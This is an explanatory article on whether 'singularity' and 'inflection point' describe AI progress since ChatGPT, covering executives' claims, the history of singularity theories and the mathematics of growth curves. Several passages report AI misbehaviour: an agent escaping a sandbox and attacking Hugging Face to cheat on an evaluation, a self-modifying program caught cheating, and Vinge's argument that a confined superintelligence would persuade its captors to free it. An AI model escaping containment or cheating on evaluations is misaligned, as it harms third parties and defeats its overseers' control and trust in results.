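# Are "singularity" and "inflection point" the right words for AI progress since ChatGPT?

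## Who says AI has reached a singularity or an inflection point?

Since late 2022, company heads, investors and journalists have applied the terms "inflection point" and "singularity" to artificial intelligence (AI). In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way, but in business talk it means a moment when everything changes. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Writers used "singularity" for decades before the present boom, nearly always about the future, but in 2026 several heads of AI companies began to use it about the present.

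The AI boom began on 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gives written answers to questions and requests typed by a user. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a stretch of text. Repeating that step produces sentences or computer code. Engineers train the model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve, then adjusting them further to favour useful answers. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the 2022 product a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Since ChatGPT's release, developers have connected language models to tools such as web browsers and programming environments to create AI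 agents. An agent works towards a goal set by a person by repeatedly taking an action, reading the result and picking its next action.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. They use two looser terms for overall ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all of it. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) shows that neither term has an agreed threshold, so one executive can say it has arrived while another says it is years away.

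### 2023: an inflection point in demand

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips are used for much of the world's AI training. On 22 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release, he declared in the company's quarterly results that "AI is at an inflection point, setting up for broad adoption" (NVIDIA, 2023). Revenue that quarter was $6.05 billion, down 21% from a year earlier, so Nvidia's sales did not yet show the change he was predicting. A year later, quarterly revenue had risen 265% to $22.1 billion, and Huang said generative AI had "hit the tipping point" (HPCwire, 2024). His "inflection point" was a very good forecast of demand for Nvidia's products, but he was not forecasting how capable AI systems would become.

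Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, used the phrase when he opened the company's annual developer conference in May 2023. He wrote that Google was seven years into being an "AI-first company" and at "an exciting inflection point" (Google, 2023). He then described writing help in Gmail and a redesign of Search, so the turning point he meant was in Google's product line. Neither man named a curve or said which way it had been bending.

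Talk of the singularity returned to the press at about the same time. In June 2023, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* reported that Silicon Valley's thinkers and entrepreneurs were "now obsessing" over the idea, which believers took to mean an irreversible shift at which AI becomes self-improving and more powerful than humankind. The "here" in the title referred only to the conversation about the singularity. Axios rated the threat level "minimal", pointed to shortages of computing power and energy, and noted that this debate comes in waves.

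### Altman's gentle singularity

In January 2025 Altman posted "near the singularity; unclear which side." The post reads as a joke, and it implies that a person could pass the singularity without noticing. Altman made that idea central to an essay he published in June.

Altman opens *The Gentle Singularity* with "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can get back out, and "takeoff" is the field's word for AI's climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Altman argues that the scientific insights behind OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3 were the unlikely part, and that they are already in hand. He adds that scientists, including some who work on AI, say AI makes them two or three times as productive, so today's tools help to make better tools. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement",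 the process in which each generation of AI systems does the work that produces a more capable one. He concedes that it differs from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved. He also describes other self-reinforcing loops, in which the money AI earns pays for more data centres and robots may one day build the factories that build more robots.

He thinks all this is gentle because people get used to things. They marvel that a machine can write a good paragraph, then soon ask when it will write a good novel. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve, and that from the inside "the singularity happens bit by bit".

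Much of Altman's argument is conditional. If AI allows a decade of research in a year, and if the first million humanoid robots can run the whole supply chain for the next ones, then the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". That is true, but the essay offers little evidence that either condition will hold, and its productivity figure is self-reported by unnamed scientists. Altman never defines the singularity, but he does predict agents doing real cognitive work in 2025, systems that can work out novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots doing tasks in the physical world in 2027.

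The idea of a horizon already crossed also fits awkwardly with a curve that has no special point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a way to reconcile the two. He told Business Insider, in remarks collected in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that someone falling into a black hole glides over the horizon and can never return, while to them "everything still seems the same as before". This picture is coherent, but it also means that the people inside have no way to check whether they have crossed.

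In an early press response, published in Fortune that June, Kahn (2025) thought Altman might well be right about passing the event horizon but doubted that the change would be gentle. He had been reading about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that modifies its own code, and its makers had caught it trying to cheat.

### 2026: from the foothills to "here"

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that people looking back would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The image implies that the singularity is close but has not arrived. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* quotes the sentence in full above a comparison of rival visions of the future. In one of them, Pope Leo's, AI is important but ultimately a normal technology. The newsletter attributes the wide differences between the visions to a factual disagreement about whether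 AGI is coming at all.

In July, Altman dropped the metaphors and said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," adding, "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported the interview alongside a post in which Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote, "We are in the Singularity." Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including an incident that same month in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Neither quotation includes a definition. Altman now placed the singularity in the present, but he still described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. Quiroz-Gutierrez saw a problem with that theory, because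 if the transformation begins while daily life looks normal, any new capability can serve as a sign that it has arrived.

In August, Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, went further than Altman on timing. They announced that the world had entered the singularity as of 1 January 2026, although a smooth curve would have no such starting date.

Several people rejected talk of a singularity that summer. Huang, an early user of "inflection point", dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that "none of [the executives] has actually defined what they mean". He tried the available definitions himself and found neither an age of abundance nor a technology beyond human control, since people can still switch it off. He did not expect a singularity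 this decade. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They regard the attack on Hugging Face as a security failure at OpenAI. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a research and advisory firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would need AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. The agent had been pursuing a task that humans gave it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

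Marcus's complaint about definitions no longer holds for everyone, because Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has defined the singularity. In May, he published a fictional story in his newsletter about what "a positive singularity might look like" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). On 17 October, he told economists and central bankers at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok that "the singularity is here" (text of the lecture in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He described it as a future, long forecast by researchers and novelists, in which AI systems drastically speed up science and technology as a whole, so that people struggle to keep up.

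As evidence, Clark said that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He also said that AI systems have contributed to proposed solutions of long-open mathematical problems, that researchers have used them to design viruses and drug candidates, and that they can increasingly operate laboratory equipment. He called these "the first signs" that AI "may be capable of doing science at the frontier", a much more hesitant claim than "the singularity is here". His definition requires science in general to speed up, which he expects "in the coming years". He quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 version of the singularity begins with greater-than-human intelligence, but Clark's own definition omits that condition. The lecture also covered the economy. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44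 Trillion* (2026) describes an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9% a year. Clark calls himself both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people behind them.

A month later, a mathematical result set off another round of claims. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed it with the company's model Claude over about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. However, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as open when VentureBeat's *AI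 is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) appeared on 27 November.

Elon Musk wrote on 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. His post named no model and offered no evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). In a reply printed by NDTV, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in twenty hours, and that no robot matches an untrained eight-year-old. He concluded, "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence." They were partly disagreeing about the word, since Musk was celebrating top performance in one field and LeCun wanted breadth. Carl Franzen wrote in VentureBeat that the world is not yet in a "post-human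 Singularity", because human researchers still set the agenda, "yet the threshold has clearly been crossed".

Other company heads began to write about "superintelligence" with alarm. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on the same day as Musk that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI could speed up nearly every field beyond what people can "understand or monitor", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which looks "ahead to superintelligence" and calls for limits on how far it may outstrip people. In an accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman warns that systems vastly beyond human understanding "may also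 be beyond our control". He and Musk had agreed in July that the singularity had come. By the end of November Musk held that superintelligence had come too, while Altman was still preparing for it, so Altman's singularity can begin before superintelligence exists.

### Five claims in two words

The Week uses one term to define the other, describing the singularity as "an inflection point at which humankind can no longer keep up" with AI's improvement of itself. This definition combines a change of direction, a speed, a feedback loop and a loss of human understanding. The speakers above make at least five claims, and each needs separate evidence because it could be true while others are false.

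1. AI made a sudden jump. Some release or date, such as ChatGPT's in November 2022 or the Collisons' New Year's Day, divides a before from an after. The sign would be a measure of ability that leaps well above its earlier trend. Altman's smooth curve is a denial of this claim.

2. AI progress has become faster. This needs no special day, only a rate of improvement that is higher than it used to be and stays higher. Fast progress at an unchanged rate would not be enough.

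3. AI is accelerating its own development. In the weak form, AI tools help people build the next system sooner. In the strong form, an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design better ones still, and the process runs away. Altman's "larval" loop is the weak form, with a hint that it will grow into the strong one.

4. AI is transforming the economy. Huang's inflection point concerned adoption and sales, Clark's scenario the output of a whole country. Nvidia's revenue can more than triple in a year without any visible change in national growth.

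5. People are losing the ability to foresee or control what happens. These are two losses, and they can come separately. The agent that attacked Hugging Face did something OpenAI's researchers had not anticipated, and OpenAI could still turn it off.

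## Where does the word "singularity" come from, and what does it claim?

Most of these claims are decades older than ChatGPT. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in print in 1958 when writing about technological progress. The statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines in 1965, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in 1983. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). These writers predicted different events with different causes, and people who use the word today often borrow from several of them.

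### A remark in an obituary

John von Neumann was a mathematician who did early work on electronic computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about how fast technology and ways of life were changing. Ulam writes that the acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

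Ulam mentions the singularity in a single sentence, which attributes it to technological progress in general and names no date or machine. Because he is paraphrasing von Neumann, it is unclear which of them chose the word. Just before that sentence, he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so the conversation may have been more about civilisation than about computers.

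Both men knew the technical meaning. In the mathematics of complex numbers, an essential singularity is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it approaches no single value, not even infinity. Ulam also describes von Neumann's political forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. This technique cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. The mathematical metaphor therefore also implies that the known part of history stops being a guide to the rest. Von Neumann's own forecasts had a mixed record. Ulam found most of his guesses about the Second World War "amazingly correct", but von Neumann also expected another calamity almost immediately after the war, and it never came.

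### Good's intelligence explosion

Good proposed that machines could overtake people by designing better machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces this mechanism to 1959, and the broader idea that machines would overtake people to a 1951 lecture by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A much more expensive machine might match a human baby, and one costing a little more might match the baby Newton. People could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

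The famous version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop that condition when they quote him. Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

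His image, a chain reaction, implies speed and a loss of human leadership, but does not by itself imply that the future is unknowable.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument whose premises a reader can accept or deny one at a time. Slightly expanded, it runs as follows:

1. People will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
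2. Soon afterwards, someone will extend the method and produce an AI more intelligent than any human.
3. That AI will be better than humans at designing AI, so it will be able to design a system more intelligent than itself.
4. Each new system will in turn design a successor that beats it by at least the same margin. (This is the premise on which the argument chiefly depends.)
5. Enough of these steps add up to superintelligence, which Chalmers places as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

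Chalmers allows more time than most people who write about the singularity, with centuries for the first step and decades for each later stage. He also assumes that no disaster, ban or loss of interest gets in the way. One of his arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on the method used to create intelligence. Human reproduction creates intelligent beings, but getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent, whereas programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

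The fourth premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%.

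If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, assuming intelligence can sensibly be measured on such a scale. If the gain starts at 10% but halves each time, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. Both processes are recursive self-improvement, but only the first is an explosion. Evidence that AI helps to build AI is therefore not enough to tell whether an explosion will follow. We also need evidence about how the gains change from one generation to the next.

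When Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked its growth assumptions as scientifically implausible in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), and argued that Chalmers fails to overcome the case for scepticism. The loop may also have more than one part. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates AI improving software from AI improving chip technology and AI improving chip production. The software and chip-technology loops together might be strong enough to run away even if the software loop alone is not.

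Another objection, which Riemer and Peter also raise, is that intelligence is not a single quantity. Chalmers has a good reply. The argument needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another ability that people care about and that rises with it. If better programmers can write still better programmers, programming ability could explode without any general intelligence. It is an open question what else would explode with it, and Chalmers finds the case more plausible for science than for happiness.

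Chalmers also describes a speed explosion, which requires no gain in intelligence. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and that AI systems running on those computers become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals keep halving, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, because speed would pass every finite value by a fixed date. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process first, though possibly at a level far beyond human capacity.

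### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge wrote fiction and taught at San Diego State University. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reprints a passage from the January 1983 issue of *Omni* in which he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was complaining partly as a novelist that anyone writing an intelligible story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

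The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that at the centre of a black hole "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge thus took from physics the idea of a limit to knowledge. That limit has nothing to do with speed, since a slow change could be just as impenetrable as a fast one.

Vinge later read Ulam's obituary and thought that von Neumann had meant something slightly different. In a 2001 interview, also in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he agreed with von Neumann that the future would be unknowable but gave a different cause, the creation of something smarter than human. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls this superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and says that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. So even a great surge of inventions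 would not meet his definition if humans were directing it.

The 1993 essay describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become superhuman through close links with computers, or through biology. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

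Vinge also explained why progress would speed up. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can test possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that could run these mental tests even faster would outpace humans by a similar margin. He thought confining it would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his captors would eventually talk them into letting him out.

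Vinge described signs that people should see before a singularity. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He felt that the time ideas took to spread had shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If no singularity was coming, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of increasingly complex machines. Progress would end after a golden age. This would be much better evidence than the signs for a singularity, which ordinary automation would produce too, because a failure to automate design would block the process.

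### Kurzweil's law and the S-curve

Kurzweil (2001) begins *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by complaining that people expect the future to be much like the present. His law holds that each stage of biological or technological evolution produces better methods for creating the next stage, so progress grows exponentially, by a constant percentage per period. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, and the growth rate itself begins to rise.

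In Kurzweil's account, the result is a merger of people and machines, whereas Good expected machines to leave people behind. Kurzweil's 2005 book divides history into six epochs, with human technology and human intelligence merging in the fifth. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines.

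*Machines of Loving Grace* traces Kurzweil's use of the word to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Here the function is the rate of progress. The term fits badly because Kurzweil's curve is exponential, and an exponential curve is finite at every date. His singularity is a very high point on a smooth curve, and he has to choose how high that point must be.

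The height of Kurzweil's curve depends on the unit he uses to measure progress. In *Reinventing humanity*, he says that the rate at which new technological approaches replace old ones doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. We can reproduce that figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the last 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Half of that total comes from the 2090s, for which there is no data yet.

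The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects that growth follows an S-curve, or logistic curve, which rises ever faster at first and then ever more slowly towards a ceiling. The early part looks exponential, so a forecaster who has seen only that part will expect far too much growth. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a related argument that progress slows as scientists go deeper into a system such as the brain, because each further advance demands more specialised knowledge. He called this slowdown a "complexity brake".

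Kurzweil had already answered the point about S-curves in 2001, in an exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had asked whether he was choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replies that adding more points only makes the trends clearer, and that the points form a "cascade" of S-curves. Each technology takes off and levels off, and then another takes over. His best example is computing, where he counts the shrinking of transistors on chips, known as Moore's law, as the fifth technology to deliver exponential growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

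This is a good answer to anyone who infers the end of computing progress from the limits of one kind of chip, but it describes past successions and gives no reason why the next technology must be ready when the present one reaches its limits. It also doesn't answer most of Allen's argument, because a complexity brake would slow research itself, and therefore every technology in the cascade. Allen's brake is close to the failure that Vinge imagined. Like Good's fourth premise, it depends on whether the problems get harder faster than the problem-solvers get better.

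Good's argument does not depend on Kurzweil's exponential curves. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend the possibility of an intelligence explosion but say they do not assume that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling would still allow machines far beyond human ability.

### Why the versions conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects an intelligence explosion, complained that people were mashing these ideas into "Singularity paste" (Yudkowsky, 2007). He separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

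- Accelerating change, Kurzweil's school, holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves and that forecasters can therefore date future inventions fairly precisely.
- The event horizon, Vinge's school, holds that minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form, the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.
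- The intelligence explosion, Good's school, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong form, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races upwards until it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky finds that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He imagines someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Nobody can make such predictions if Vinge's strong claim is right, and if Good is right, they greatly underestimate the speed of progress, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would have taken over the research.

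Kurzweil's dates show why the singularity cannot be both a point on a known curve and the place where prediction ends. A smooth trend can lead up to such a horizon, and Vinge used hardware trends this way. But if machines match people in 2029 and soon surpass them, then 2045 probably lies beyond the horizon, and Kurzweil still predicts the billionfold increase for that year.

The strong event-horizon claim is doubtful, because the outcome of a future can be fairly predictable even when its details are not. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He says a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. That is true, but a weak player could still predict that Deep Blue would win.

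*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) found nine meanings of the word in the literature. Besides those of the three schools, "singularity" can refer simply to the arrival of superintelligence, or to a phase transition in which society reorganises itself, for instance because artificial minds succeed humanity. It can also mean a crisis caused by growing complexity. Few people, if any, believe in literally infinite progress, and Sandberg warns critics against rejecting every other version because infinities are physically impossible.

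One item on his list is "inflexion point", which defines the singularity as the middle of an S-curve, where progress is at its fastest and begins to slow down. Modis uses the word this way, as did the Extropians, a futurist movement of the 1990s. This is almost the opposite of what a chief executive means by an inflection point, because the acceleration is ending. Yudkowsky dismisses it as a definition without an argument. That seems a little harsh, because it implies a lasting slowdown, which people could check.

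Sandberg also describes a singularity without acceleration. Suppose that machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. People notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, and the range of human intelligence is narrow. A machine that had improved steadily for decades would then seem to observers to jump from stupid to brilliant in a short time.

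The same observation can support one sense and damage another. A lasting slowdown, for example, would help Modis and hurt Kurzweil.

| Sense of "singularity" | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Rates of improvement keep rising across many technologies, and a successor takes over whenever one stalls | A leading technology levels off and nothing replaces it for many years |
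| Inflection point of an S-curve (Modis, in Sandberg's list) | Progress peaks and then slows for good, although spending and effort do not fall | Rates of improvement go on rising |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | AI systems design their successors with less and less human help, and the gain per generation holds steady or grows | AI does most of the design work, yet each generation gains less than the last |
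| Arrival of superintelligence (necessary for Vinge) | A system far surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including work outside the usual tests | The best systems still fail at intellectual tasks that ordinary people manage |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | After smarter-than-human systems appear, well-informed forecasts of broad outcomes become no better than guesses | Such forecasts stay about as accurate as before |
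| Phase transition (Sandberg) | Artificial minds, or new combinations of people and machines, take over the main decisions of society | People and their existing institutions still make those decisions and can reverse them |
| Infinite progress (Sandberg) | No measurement could confirm it; growth that kept outrunning any exponential would be suggestive | Growth runs into a physical limit |

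## What curves do "inflection point" and "singularity" describe?

"Inflection point" and "singularity" have exact meanings in mathematics. Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth curves differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as a quantity gets bigger. The rate stays the same on an exponential curve, falls on a logistic curve, and rises on a hyperbolic curve. Of these three, only the logistic curve has an inflection point and only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity, so a person who applies both words to the same smooth trend is describing two different futures.

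### The middle of an S-curve

The slope of a curve shows how fast a quantity is changing, and the second derivative shows how fast the slope is changing. A rising curve bends upwards where its second derivative is positive, which means growth is speeding up, and bends downwards where it is negative, which means growth is slowing. An inflection point is where the second derivative changes sign.

A logistic curve, the S-curve in Modis's objection to Kurzweil, has one such place. With a ceiling of 100, its formula is x = 100 / (1 + e^(−kt)), where t is time, e is a constant of about 2.718 and k sets the pace. If k = 1, the curve takes these values:

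| Time | Height | Slope (gain per unit of time) | Slope as a percentage of height |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 88.1% |
| −1 | 26.9 | 19.7 | 73.1% |
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1 | 19.7 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 88.1 | 10.5 | 11.9% |

Growth is fastest at time 0, halfway to the ceiling, and slows after that. An executive who announced an inflection point on this curve would be saying that growth was already at its fastest and that the quantity could at most double.

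A curve can also change from bending downwards to bending upwards, which is closer to what executives usually mean. To call ChatGPT's release an inflection point of this kind, they would have to show that AI progress was slowing before November 2022 and speeding up afterwards.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) use "inflection point" strictly in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. Their data come from METR, a research non-profit that measures the "time horizon" of AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR had reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. They concluded that AI capabilities might soon level off.

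They also offered a reason. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason through a problem in steps before answering. If reasoning multiplies a model's basic ability, and each follows its own S-curve, the product can look exponential while either is still climbing, then flatten once both have flattened. This resembles Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, except that Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that another breakthrough will come in time. When they fitted this two-part model, they got an inflection point of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

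Later data count against the single S-curve, which could rise to no more than twice its June 2025 height. An exponential with METR's doubling time would pass that limit by January 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart, which ran to May 2026, still showed an exponential increase. The two-part model is harder to dismiss because its later inflection point falls after the chart's last entry. Ge and colleagues presented neither curve as a firm forecast and conceded that the data alone could not rule out continued exponential growth.

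### Grove's strategic inflection point

The business sense of "inflection point" comes from Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel and popularised the phrase in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*. Foroux's *The Inflection Curve of Business* quotes his definition of a strategic inflection point as a time in a business's life "when its fundamentals are about to change". The change may lift the business to new heights or be the beginning of its end.

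Grove, an engineer, correctly explains in the chapter *A "10X" Change* that the second derivative changes sign at an inflection point. He then applies the idea to the forces around a company, such as its competitors, its customers and the makers of products that work with its own. When one of these forces becomes about ten times as strong, the old way of doing business stops working. Grove draws this as a curve that splits in two. The upper branch turns upwards and has a true inflection point. The lower branch, which represents a company that fails at its strategic inflection point, passes over a peak and keeps bending downwards, so it has no inflection point in the mathematical sense.

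In *Inflection points and industry change*, Phillips, Hwang and Limprayoon (2016) examined how well the two meanings match and found one good match, in a model where a new product spreads against people's resistance to change. The contest between supporters and resisters is decided at or near the S-curve's inflection point, around the middle of the curve. The match fails when a company revives an ageing product or a new technology replaces an old one. In those cases one S-curve ends and another begins, and the change between them can be too erratic to be a point on any smooth curve.

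Grove admitted in a lecture to management scholars, published as *Keynote Transcript* (1998), that he had never found a satisfactory test for recognising a strategic inflection point. He advised managers to imagine they had one bullet and ask which competitor they would shoot. If the answer changes, something important may have happened. Another warning sign is that respected colleagues suddenly seem to be talking gibberish. He argued that business data describe the past and that a strategic inflection point begins as a minor activity, so "you will never find it in data".

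His own example shows that this goes too far. The cheapest personal computers had grown from 3–5% of American retail sales to about 20%. Intel's new processors had once taken three years to move from the most expensive machines to the cheapest, and now took 12 to 18 months. Intel could not have predicted the change from these figures, but they did show that it was under way while there was still time to act.

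A claim that AI has brought an industry to a strategic inflection point therefore needs four kinds of evidence:

- The speaker names the industry, since the same change can ruin one business and enrich another.
- Some force on that industry has become many times stronger, for example because a competitor can now offer the same service at a tenth of the price.
- Companies that keep their old strategy lose ground to those that change it.
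- The old conditions do not return.

Most of this evidence arrives late. Grove thought such a point was hard to locate even in retrospect, so a chief executive who announces one is making a judgement about the future. Huang made such a judgement when he announced one in 2023, and Nvidia's sales soon supported it.

### Exponential growth has no turning point

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. Each year's gain is larger than the last, so the curve always bends upwards. Its second derivative never changes sign, so it has no inflection point.

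An exponential curve seems to have a "knee", where a long flat stretch gives way to a steep climb. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, its curve on a ten-year graph appears to lift off around year 7, when it reaches 128, an eighth of the graph's height. On a twenty-year graph, which goes up to 1,048,576, the whole first decade looks flat, and the curve reaches an eighth of the height in year 17. However long the graph, the knee in this sense comes three doublings before the right-hand edge.

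Even when the knee is defined more exactly, as the point where the curve bends most sharply, stretching an axis still moves it, so "knee of the curve" is a poor name for a historical event. An inflection point does not move, because stretching an axis cannot turn an upward bend into a downward one. As Altman says, an exponential looks flat behind and vertical ahead, but it looks that way from every point on it, so the view from 2026 would not be evidence that 2026 is special.

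A logarithmic scale removes the illusion because it gives each doubling the same vertical distance, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate changes the line's slope.

### Trend breaks and the choice of unit

The testable version of "everything changed" is a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of a measured trend. Suppose a measure doubles every year for three years and every six months after that. Its values from year 0 to year 5 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 32 and 128. On an ordinary graph, the curve bends upwards throughout, so the change at year 3 is hard to spot. On a logarithmic scale, the graph is a straight line that becomes twice as steep at year 3.

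To test for such a break, a statistician fits a single straight line to the logarithms of the data, then fits two lines that meet at the suspected date. The two lines will always fit at least as well because they have more freedom, so the test is whether they improve the fit by more than chance would produce. If the statistician chose the date because the data seemed to bend there, the test must account for all the other dates they could have chosen. The data must also extend well beyond the suspected date, or nobody can tell a lasting change from a brief run of good results. In a sudden jump, by contrast, the line steps up to a higher level and then continues at its old slope.

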